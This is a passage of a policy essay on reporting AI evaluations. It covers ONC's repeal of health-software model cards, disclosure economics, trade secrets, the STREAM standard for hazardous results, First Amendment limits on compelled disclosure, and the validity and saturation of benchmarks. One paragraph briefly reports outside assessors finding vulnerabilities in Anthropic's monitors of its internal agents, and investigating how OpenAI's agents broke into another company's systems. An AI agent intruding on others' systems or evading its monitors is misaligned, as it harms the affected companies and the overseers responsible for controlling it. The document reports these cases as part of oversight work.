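In its proposal, published in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025, ONC relied heavily on the low use of model cards. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to study source attributes while treating patients. ONC said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to adopt a tool.

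The evidence for this is thin. For the claim about clinicians, ONC cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for developers of electronic health records. The group's members had to write the cards, and it sent the letter less than four months after the compliance deadline. ONC cites no usage logs or hospital surveys. In its statement about the single doctor, nurse or administrator, ONC reports a lack of published evidence, which does not establish that there were none.

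ONC did have usage figures for other features. The same proposal cites developers' test reports for 2024, in which Epic, one of the largest record companies, said its customers had reconciled 66 million medications using software that merges medication lists from different providers. HTI-1 had also required developers to report metrics on how their software is used, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC could have asked how many times users in each job opened a card. Developers could probably have supplied this, since record systems routinely log what users open.

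Supporters of the cards did not supply the missing evidence about their use either. Hospitals had two months to send examples of a card that changed a decision, and ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal. California's attorney general submitted the most detailed defence discussed here. He offered evidence that hospitals want such information but did not say how often they had used it.

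### The benefits that ONC had predicted

When ONC adopted the model cards, it expected them to help hospitals choose more accurate tools. In one of its two examples, sepsis, it estimated that better detection could save up to $3 billion over ten years because hospitals would switch to models that catch more cases. In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC wrote that it had found no research showing any such improvement and understood that the benefits were not occurring.

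The original estimate depended on hospitals reading the cards for several sepsis tools, noticing that one performed better, switching to it, and treating patients earlier as a result. ONC judged this ten-year forecast when the cards had been in use for less than one year, and many hospitals would not have chosen a new sepsis tool in that time. The lack of results is a reason to doubt the $3 billion, which was speculative from the start, but it is little evidence about whether the cards would have had some smaller effect later.

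The history of sepsis tools gives some idea of how such an effect might look. Researchers published an outside test of a widely used commercial sepsis model in 2021, and in 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis algorithm after criticism of its false alarms. The pressure came from people who tested the tool, not from a model card. A card could have helped by showing earlier that no outside test existed, or by bringing the results to hospitals that do not follow medical journals.

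### The missing cost figure

ONC also argued that the cards were a burden and held back innovation, but the published savings estimates do not show how large that burden was. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026), ONC estimated that the proposed changes to certification would save more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of 4,000 hours per developer. The health department estimated that the final rule would save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). It is wrong to quote that figure as the cost of model cards, because both estimates cover every change in their version of the rule, including changes unrelated to AI, such as to how family health history is recorded.

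Some of the cost that developers complained about came from a separate HTI-1 requirement that certified software support predictive tools that use any item in a national list of standard patient data. Developers told ONC that this was expensive and of doubtful value, and ONC agreed that a prediction is unlikely to depend on, for instance, the type of a patient's telephone number. HTI-5 narrows that list, which ONC could have done while keeping the model cards.

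The cards certainly took some work. Drummond Group, which advises developers on certification, called the attributes a significant area of complexity and suggested that companies might need outside experts. In early 2024 the EHR Association complained that the deadlines left too little time to develop, test and install the changes, according to Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* (2024). Much of this effort went into building screens and fields, which a developer does once. Companies had already paid for that work by the time ONC proposed the repeal, so the repeal saves them only the cost of updating the cards and writing new ones.

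### Uneven coverage and a change of policy

Apart from cost, developers objected that certified health record companies had to provide model cards to their customers, while other technology companies selling similar AI tools to the same hospitals did not. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat similar products alike.

This complaint about competition is fair. The uneven coverage also made the cards less useful, since a hospital comparing a certified company's tool with a start-up's would often have a card for only one of them. But this is at least as good an argument for wider coverage as for repeal. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, objected that ONC was reducing transparency to the "lowest common denominator".

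The repeal also followed a change of government. ONC had cited two of President Biden's executive orders when it adopted the cards. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and ordered agencies to review actions taken under the one on AI. ONC said it was removing the cards partly to comply with the new policy, although it noted that it had first proposed them six months before Biden's AI order. Bonta replied that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying its decision on the evidence. Because the administration wanted fewer rules on AI anyway, the repeal is weaker evidence about the value of the cards than a neutral regulator's decision would have been.

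### The case for keeping the cards

The American Hospital Association supported much of HTI-5 but asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion, including the cards, unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The request matters because ONC had designed the cards for hospital customers. The association represents hospitals, not individual clinicians, so its position is compatible with the developers' claim that few clinicians looked at the cards.

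The letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), which Bonta signed, describes an inquiry his office began in August 2022 into hospitals' use of algorithms. Many hospitals told investigators that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and vendors often treated the important details as proprietary. Some hospitals removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this had reduced bias.

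A 2019 study in *Science* showed that removing race as an input may not help. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, and it measured need by past healthcare costs. Black patients tend to have less access to care and therefore cost less, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card that stated only whether race was an input could have reassured a hospital about this tool. The attributes on the tool's output and on its fairness in test data would have been more useful, provided the developer had measured fairness against patients' actual health.

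Bonta also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. However, people who join such a coalition probably care more about the subject than most, and rating transparency as important takes less effort than reading a model card. The coalition's introduction of its own model cards in 36 health systems is better evidence of demand, because it suggests that some hospitals will make the effort to use them. Opponents of the rule can also cite these cards, since they did not need a federal mandate.

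Bonta accepted that some providers might struggle with the cards, but he thought ONC should revise them to make them more useful. A shorter card might have kept, for example, the demographic inputs, the known risks and the results of outside tests. ONC removed every attribute instead. The final rule even drops the list of attributes for guideline-based tools, although federal rules already required some of them, such as the developer's name and the funding source, before HTI-1.

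### Who does the checking after repeal

Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals remain responsible for discrimination when they use an AI tool. The regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. Model cards supplied this information. In its 2024 advice to clinicians, ONC presented the decision-support requirements as a way to help meet these duties. Bonta argued that ONC had counted the burden on developers but ignored the burden that repeal would place on providers.

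Repeal raises the total amount of work only if enough hospitals ask for the information that the card would have contained. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a developer needs ten hours for each attribute, or 310 hours for a card, and sells the tool to 200 hospitals. If every hospital spends ten hours getting the same facts by email and phone, the hospitals spend 2,000 hours in total, and the developer has to answer 200 sets of questions. If only 20 hospitals ask, they spend 200 hours, which is less than the card would have taken. Low use of the cards therefore also matters to the argument about cost.

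Hospitals that do not ask for disclosure are a separate concern. A large hospital system can make disclosure a condition of the contract, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff who know what to ask. It may accept the vendor's word, as many hospitals in the California inquiry did. Repeal would then reduce the hours spent on checking because these hospitals would check less.

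In the final rule, ONC responded to the general complaint about costs by saying that customers probably already pay for the removed functions in the price of the software, and that separate charges would make those costs easier to see. In its economic analysis, ONC also assumed that developers would invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices. Together, these statements offer hospitals little reassurance, because a hospital would keep paying the same price for the software and would also have to spend staff time or pay fees to get information that used to come with it.

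ONC had a better answer for many of the other features in HTI-5. Family health history, for instance, is so well established in record software that developers will probably keep it without a rule. ONC could hardly say the same of the cards, having argued that nobody used them. Whether developers keep the cards will depend mainly on contracts, and the law firms' advice reflects this. Legal 500's November 2026 guide to the final rule recommends that providers review their software agreements, and the National Law Review advises developers to check what contracts, medical-device rules and discrimination law still require of them.

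ONC did change other parts of its proposal after the consultation. It had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, but it removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. It kept the privacy and security criteria, which the American Hospital Association had also defended. ONC deleted the model cards in full, as proposed, though they are not counted among the 14 removals because they were part of a revised criterion. Hospitals and clinicians had objected that deleting the cards would shift the vetting of AI onto them. ONC repeated developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the cards, and indicated that it might return to AI oversight in a later rule.

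### What low use would mean

Even if clinicians almost never opened the cards, the reason would matter. The content may have been useless to them, or useful but hidden several clicks away when they had to make a decision. Or the people who needed it may have been those who select and configure a hospital's software, in which case clinicians' behaviour would not show whether the cards were useful. A hospital with 2,000 clinicians might have a committee of three that approves AI tools. If only those three read the card, about 0.15% of potential readers would have opened it, but their decision would affect every patient on whom the hospital used the tool.

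Each explanation predicts something different, and hospitals and developers could collect the data to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Access logs | If the card becomes easier to reach | Hospital decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is useless | Few readers in any job, and few who return | More openings at most, with the same clinical choices | No change in which tools hospitals adopt |
| The card is in the wrong place | Few readers, most of whom had to search for it | More openings, and some clinicians overrule or ignore the tool when it does not suit the patient | Little change in purchasing |
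| The readers are purchasers | Few clinicians, but committee members before a purchase or installation | Little change among clinicians | Committees reject tools, test them locally or restrict their use |

The logs would have to record the reader's job and the date, because a single total wouldn't show which visits came from a committee. A hospital could test the effect of placement by showing a short version of the card beside the prediction in half its wards and leaving it behind a link in the others. To study purchasing decisions, researchers would need minutes of committee meetings or interviews with members, since a committee might read one printed copy, which the software wouldn't record. They would also need to check what the cards contained, since a card might attract few readers because it had little information, for example if the developer had marked every outside test as unavailable.

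The evidence weakly favours the explanation about purchasers. The developers' complaint concerned clinicians who are treating patients and have the least time to read about training data. The difficulties that hospitals described to California's investigators arose when they bought and assessed tools, and the hospitals' own association asked ONC to keep the cards. None of this proves that purchasing committees used them. The published evidence does not establish either ONC's claim that the cards had no value or the supporters' claim that hospitals relied on them.

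After the repeal, some developers may keep their cards and others may let them lapse. Researchers could then compare hospitals to see which notice, which write the 31 attributes into their contracts, and which stop asking for them. Developers that drop their cards could also report how many hours they save, which would provide the missing figure for how much work the cards take. ONC has begun work on its next rule, HTI-6, and could propose it before the end of 2026. If that rule brings back any form of card, a requirement to count its readers by job would add very little to the cost.

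## Trade secrets, reputation, security and compelled speech

The health-software cards went only to users of the product. Most other proposals would make evaluation results public, and developers would object to that even if the paperwork cost nothing. A weak score may drive customers away, a description of a test may help a rival, and some details may help a criminal. In the United States, developers can also argue that requiring them to publish violates their right to free speech.

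### Reputation and the meaning of silence

A developer that publishes uneven results, such as strong coding and weak safety, may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing. The standard reply comes from separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Buyers know that a seller with good results would want to show them, so they treat silence as a sign of bad ones. Sellers therefore publish even when no law requires it.

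Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each firm knows its own quality, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no firm publishes its quality, buyers value every product at the average, 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Once those firms have published, the remaining firms average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst firm has no reason to publish.

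The argument fails if publishing costs something. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only firms above t publish, buyers value the silent firms at their average quality, t/2. A firm at t that publishes receives t and pays the cost, c. It does equally well either way when t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c, so every firm below 2c stays silent. At a cost of 10, the weakest fifth of firms stay silent, and buyers value them at 10. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes.

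| Firm's quality | What it keeps if publishing is voluntary (c = 10) | What it keeps under a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 (stays silent) | −5 |
| 15 | 10 (stays silent) | 5 |
| 20 | 10 (either way) | 10 |
| 80 | 70 (publishes) | 70 |

A mandate makes the weakest fifth publish too, which raises the average cost per firm from 8 to 10. Buyers do not gain on average, because they were already paying 10 for silent products worth 10 on average. The case for a mandate therefore has to rest on effects outside this simple example, such as the incentive to improve. A silent firm that raises its quality from 5 to 15 earns nothing extra, but under a mandate it would earn 10 more. Publication may also protect people who never buy the product but could be harmed by it. However, firms with quality below 10 would lose money under a mandate and might leave the market.

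Large AI developers do not fit the example well. On the earlier figures, writing up their tests costs them less than 0.01% of revenue, which should deter almost none of them from publishing. Yet Reuel and colleagues found that public records lacked most of the basic test conditions. Either publishing harms developers in other ways, such as by revealing trade secrets, or buyers do not treat missing information as a warning. This makes it hard to argue both that reporting is too expensive to require and that the market will produce it without a mandate. If reporting is expensive, many developers of weak products will not do it voluntarily, and if it is inexpensive, the cost objection loses most of its force.

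Buyers may be right not to penalise silence, because some firms have never run the test. Suppose that publishing is free but half the firms, of every quality, have no results, and buyers cannot tell which. A firm with results then publishes only if it beats the average of all silent firms, including the untested ones, whose own average is 50. The cut-off t solves t + t²/200 = 50, so it is about 41. Firms with results below 41 can stay silent, and buyers cannot distinguish them from untested firms. A duty to test would prevent this even without a duty to publish, and so would a compulsory field that distinguished "not tested" from "tested but withheld".

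Sometimes buyers don't know that there is anything to ask about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Doctors could hardly draw conclusions from a gap they had not noticed. Vioxx is an extreme case, chosen as a warning, but it shows that a company can obscure worrying data for years even when its buyers are experts.

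A mandate also addresses part of the reputation objection, because much of the damage comes from being the only company to publish. If rivals have to report in the same format, customers can see their weak scores as well. But this works only for rivals that the law covers. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws would still compete with smaller developers that could withhold their scores.

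Some developers may worry more about lawsuits than about lost sales. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit does not challenge a reporting duty, but a developer could reasonably fear that a plaintiff would use its published scores in a similar case. Vague assurances of safety give it at least as much reason to worry. A report that gives the score, the test and its conditions makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend.

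### What a rival could learn from the fields

Most fields on an evaluation report reveal little about how a developer built its model. The name of a public benchmark, the metric, the number of questions and the score describe the finished product, and a competitor can often run the same test by paying for access. The prompt and the harness are more sensitive, because a company may have spent months learning how to get good results from its model. A limit on computing per task might help competitors estimate running costs. A private set of test questions also has commercial value, which it loses if other developers train on it.

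STREAM's checklist includes some of these sensitive items. It asks developers to describe in sufficient detail their elicitation techniques, the methods they used to draw out the model's best performance. It also aims not to require disclosure of proprietary methods, and McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed items that their expert reviewers flagged as sensitive. Developers can often satisfy both aims. For example, a developer could state that the model had a tool for running code and ten attempts at each question, without publishing the tool's code. Readers could then interpret the score but not reproduce it exactly.

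The best-documented trade-secret dispute concerns training data. California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, describing it in the complaint as a regime that "hands competitors a roadmap", according to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026). In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, because it had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection.

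Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. This is some evidence that the duty is bearable, although a company can post a summary too general to reveal any secrets or inform anyone. xAI may still produce better evidence. xAI also argues that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. AB 2013 also applies to systems that developers released before the law existed, but a rule that covered only future releases would avoid that complaint.

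The secrecy argument should be weaker for test results than for training data. Datasets are used to build the product and outsiders cannot easily discover them, whereas test results describe what the product does. xAI draws a similar contrast in its complaint, where it says consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how an end-product performs" than in technical details about datasets. That is a sensible objection to AB 2013, but it supports a duty to publish evaluations.

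### Redaction, confidential filing and outside assessors

Legislators can require reporting and still protect secrets. California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These terms are fairly generous to developers, because the developer makes the first judgement about what is secret and no outsider automatically reads the redacted text.

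Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send a full Model Report to the AI Office, whose staff have a legal duty to protect confidential information. The companies publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. A company can therefore describe its harness to the regulator without revealing it to competitors. However, the public has to trust that officials read the report and would act on it. Customers also get less help in choosing a product, which matters if reporting is meant to inform them.

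A third approach gives outside assessors access to the secrets and asks them to report their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside a developer's offices, with the same kind of access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see it first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and they would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

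| Route | Who sees the full account | What the public sees | Who decides what to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report with redactions (SB 53) | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The report, with reasons for the gaps | The developer |
| Report filed with a regulator (EU Code) | The AI Office | A summary, where necessary | The developer, for the public summary |
| Report by outside assessors (Charnock and colleagues) | The assessors | A detailed report each quarter | The assessors, subject to the developer's narrow right to redact |

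The difference matters most when a redaction concerns a weak result. Suppose a model fails 30 of 100 safety tests, and the developer redacts the description of the harness as a trade secret. Under SB 53, a reader learns that something about the harness is missing and why. Under the assessors' approach, the reader would also learn whether the missing passage changes how the 30 failures should be interpreted, for example because the developer had switched on a filter that its customers do not get. A legislature could adopt this feature for any public report by requiring an independent party to state whether each redaction is material.

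Charnock and colleagues concede that outside assessors working on site may see more sensitive information than remote testers do, sometimes by accident. They suggest supervision, limits on what assessors may take away, and a waiting period before an assessor can work for a competitor. They also concede that developers may fear that assessors will discover improprieties. Clear rules for publication can reduce this fear, but a review would have little value if the rules prevented it from finding anything embarrassing.

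Two early trials suggest that the arrangement can work on a small scale. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks probing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later that year METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems, but could not query the model involved. Both trials examined a company's internal safeguards, whereas an evaluation report mostly covers a model's scores, so such assessments would supplement the report but could not replace it. Both trials also depended on the companies' consent.

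### Information hazards and STREAM's answer

An information hazard is a true detail whose publication could help someone do harm. Tests of chemical and biological capabilities contain many, because a realistic question about a dangerous task, published with its answer, may teach someone how to do part of it. Developers and governments also worry about attention hazards, where publication alerts malicious people to something they might have overlooked. Even without technical content, a high score could show them which model is worth trying. The danger is greater if the model can be downloaded, since its developer cannot recall it or add safeguards to every copy.

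Under STREAM's procedure for these cases, the developer leaves the sensitive detail out of the public report and shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The report then confirms that the developer has shared this specific information and includes the body's statement about it, which STREAM calls an attestation. A developer that follows the whole procedure loses no marks for the omission, and it may use the same procedure for hazards that the standard does not mention.

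McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Most of the criteria cover information that would be of little use to an attacker, such as the number of questions, how the developer graded the answers, the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score and how well humans did on the same test.

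The criterion that is hardest to meet safely asks for a sample question and answer. STREAM allows a developer to redact major parts if the sample still conveys how complex the task is. The example in the standard removes the pathogen's name and the technical steps. It keeps the general form of the task, the approximate length of the longer missing passages, and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile within the test. Readers can tell roughly how demanding the test is but learn almost nothing about how to carry out the task.

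A developer can also publish its reasoning about the score. In another of STREAM's examples, a company decides before the test that a result below 60%, the score of a novice with an undergraduate science background, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be weak evidence of the skill and call for more tests. Outsiders can criticise this reasoning without seeing the questions, for instance by asking whether multiple-choice questions are too easy a substitute for laboratory work.

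The procedure is stricter than SB 53, which allows redactions for public safety but does not require an independent body to read what the developer removed. It also makes it harder for a company to use security as an excuse for hiding a poor test, though how much harder depends on what the body attests. "The company gave us its 48 questions" gives readers little assurance, while "we read the 48 questions and they match the public description" supports the report on a point that readers cannot check. A law that adopted STREAM's approach would have to specify what the body must confirm and who chooses and pays it. It would also need to allow time for the reading, since outside testers already complain of having only days to study a model before release.

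If publishing an exact score would draw attention to a dangerous ability, the developer could publish only whether the model passed its threshold and give the score to the independent body. Even that could attract people who want to misuse the model, so some results may have to stay confidential until safeguards are in place. These are good reasons for exceptions in a reporting law, but they do not apply to results for arithmetic, translation or most other subjects, and they do not justify withholding an entire report on biological tests.

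### When the US government can compel a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from some laws that force them to speak. How strict a test a court applies depends on the kind of speech the law compels. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Commercial speech, broadly speech connected with selling something, gets less protection. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to it, using the test from the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

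The Supreme Court set an easier test for some disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their case would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under the test, a state may compel purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Supporters of evaluation reports would like courts to use this test, because a benchmark score looks like a fact about a product.

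*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a different kind of report. California had required large social-media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this probably compelled non-commercial speech, because a company had to express a view on controversial categories that the state had chosen. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail.

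The same court made a similar distinction in a climate case on 9 November 2026. One California law requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court treated a company's data on its own emissions and purchased energy as commercial speech and let that requirement proceed under intermediate scrutiny. It found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. One was to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which companies would often have to estimate. The other was the climate-risk report, which required companies to make predictions about matters such as future legislation and value judgements on a contested subject.

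Neither case was about AI, but together they suggest how courts might treat the parts of an evaluation report.

| Content | Closest precedent | Likely treatment in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Score, metric and conditions of the developer's own test | A company's own emissions | Intermediate scrutiny; fair chance of surviving |
| Results that customers obtained with the model | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Possibly strict scrutiny |
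| Forecasts of capability or judgements of overall risk | Climate-risk reports | Possibly strict scrutiny |
| Rates of "misinformation" under a state's definition | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Probably strict scrutiny |

A test result involves some judgement. The safety score of 80.6 on the OLMo card is an average over six datasets, and somebody had to decide what counted as a safe answer. But if developers choose their own benchmarks, a reporting law only requires them to state which test they ran and the result. A law that made them all use one official measure of bias or toxicity would be easier to attack as a demand to adopt the state's opinion, so on contested subjects like these a reporting standard is easier to defend legally than a testing standard.

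Some existing requirements fall in between. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. California could argue that this only asks a company to summarise its own work in its own words. A developer could reply that the assessment is a prediction about uncertain events, much like a climate-risk report. STREAM raises the same problem, since its criteria include overall conclusions about risk, forecasts of near-term performance and disagreements over interpretation. These can be the most useful parts of a report for a regulator, but they are probably also the hardest to compel.

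### The xAI case and what it could change

The xAI case may soon settle which test applies to AI disclosure laws. Judge Bernal held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives buyers information for choosing between AI products. He thought the law might well meet the *Zauderer* test, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He also said, in extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later, for instance by showing that the required summaries are of little use to consumers.

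xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's position and mentioned recent decisions that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Questions at a hearing are an imperfect guide to the outcome, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues.

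The court's reasoning could matter more than the fate of AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants strict scrutiny and that a broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Supporters of AB 2013 quoted there think this unlikely, but warn that intermediate scrutiny gives companies enough of an argument to keep suing, so laws could stop and start unpredictably. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, asked in a brief for a relaxed test where a law promotes accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*).

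Evidence about readers would be important under intermediate scrutiny. In the climate case, the court rejected one of California's arguments, that the emissions reports would prevent misleading speech, because the state had not supported it with evidence. A state defending a mandatory evaluation report would want to show that buyers use the results. The federal health-software rule is a poor precedent here, since neither side could say how many people had opened the cards. A state could gather such evidence by testing a draft form on buyers before passing the law.

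A set format also helps answer xAI's argument that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. Judge Bernal said the phrase "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear on its own, but that the list of topics after it made the duty clear enough for now. Named fields with definitions would give developers even less reason to complain that they don't know what to publish.

No American court appears to have ruled on a duty to publish AI evaluation results. The nearest dispute is xAI's April 2026 challenge to Colorado's SB 24-205, a law due to take effect that June. Among other duties, the law required developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce algorithmic discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* reports that xAI objected to these disclosures as compelled speech and claimed more broadly that the law would force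 it to change its chatbot's answers. The federal Justice Department joined the case against Colorado on separate, equal protection grounds. Because the state had defined the discrimination developers had to look for, these disclosures are closer to those in *X Corp.* than disclosing a maths score would be.

Courts may eventually block even requirements to report factual results. The climate decision was two to one, and the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions law entirely. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he argued that a company's disclosures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. A larger panel or the Supreme Court could take up that argument. The lower court must also decide whether the emissions law can survive without the part on suppliers and customers. If it cannot, California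 will probably lose the valid requirements along with the invalid one. A legislature that wants both test results and risk forecasts would be wise to put them in separate provisions and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

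## The objection that evaluation science is too immature for a fixed format

Many researchers expect that a reporting law, even one that survived in court, would impose a bad format. Which tests are useful depends on the task and the users, so a good score on school maths questions in English is a poor guide to how well a model would tutor pupils in Swahili. Researchers also disagree about what makes a benchmark good, so any format written now would include practices that they later abandon. Because law changes slowly, developers would have to keep following those practices until legislators or regulators updated the format.

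Changing a mandated format can be slow. ONC needed a year just to delete the model cards from the US health-software rule, and replacing one field with a better one could take as long.

### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers intended. It can fail in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American maths contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME may therefore not predict how well it performs on problems with larger numbers.

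This example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of the problem. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts assess those that remained. This left 445 papers, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

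Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This makes the review's percentages less precise, but it also supports the objection, because experts using the same questionnaire could not always agree on what a benchmark paper had done. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and these may be better or worse.

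However, Bean and colleagues call for shared standards in the same sentence that describes the science as "still in its early stages". They propose a checklist for benchmark designers and recommend publishing it with an explanation for every item skipped. That is close to a standardised report, though it describes the benchmark rather than the model.

### How quickly benchmarks stop separating models

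A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score about the same on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, drawn mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when chance could explain the gap and close to 0 when the gap is clearly real.

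By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. Even if a regulator renewed its list of compulsory benchmarks every two years, many of them would probably still be unable to distinguish between the leading models.

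The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They did not want a few very large benchmarks to dominate, so they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. The standard errors of those scores would be calculated as if the benchmark had only 20 questions.

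| Questions counted (illustrative) | Standard error of the gap | R | Saturation index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the square root of 400) | 7.8 points | 0.39 | 0.86 | High |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 1.72 | 0.05 | Low |

The same scores lead to opposite conclusions. When Akhtar and colleagues tried both methods on their data, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated. The index also falls automatically as a benchmark gets longer, which probably explains part of their finding that larger benchmarks saturate less. Researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of saturation, so a law requiring developers to report it would be premature.

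Saturation is also less of a problem for a report than for a competition. The index compares only the top five models, and a saturated benchmark may still distinguish between the smaller models that a school or small company might buy. If every leading model passes a sound safety test, buyers will want to know that too.

### The withdrawal of two coding benchmarks

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support from two widely used coding benchmarks. The first, SWE-bench Verified, measures whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, using hidden tests to check each fix. It was already a corrected version of the original SWE-bench. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, and in August 2024 OpenAI published the 500 that passed.

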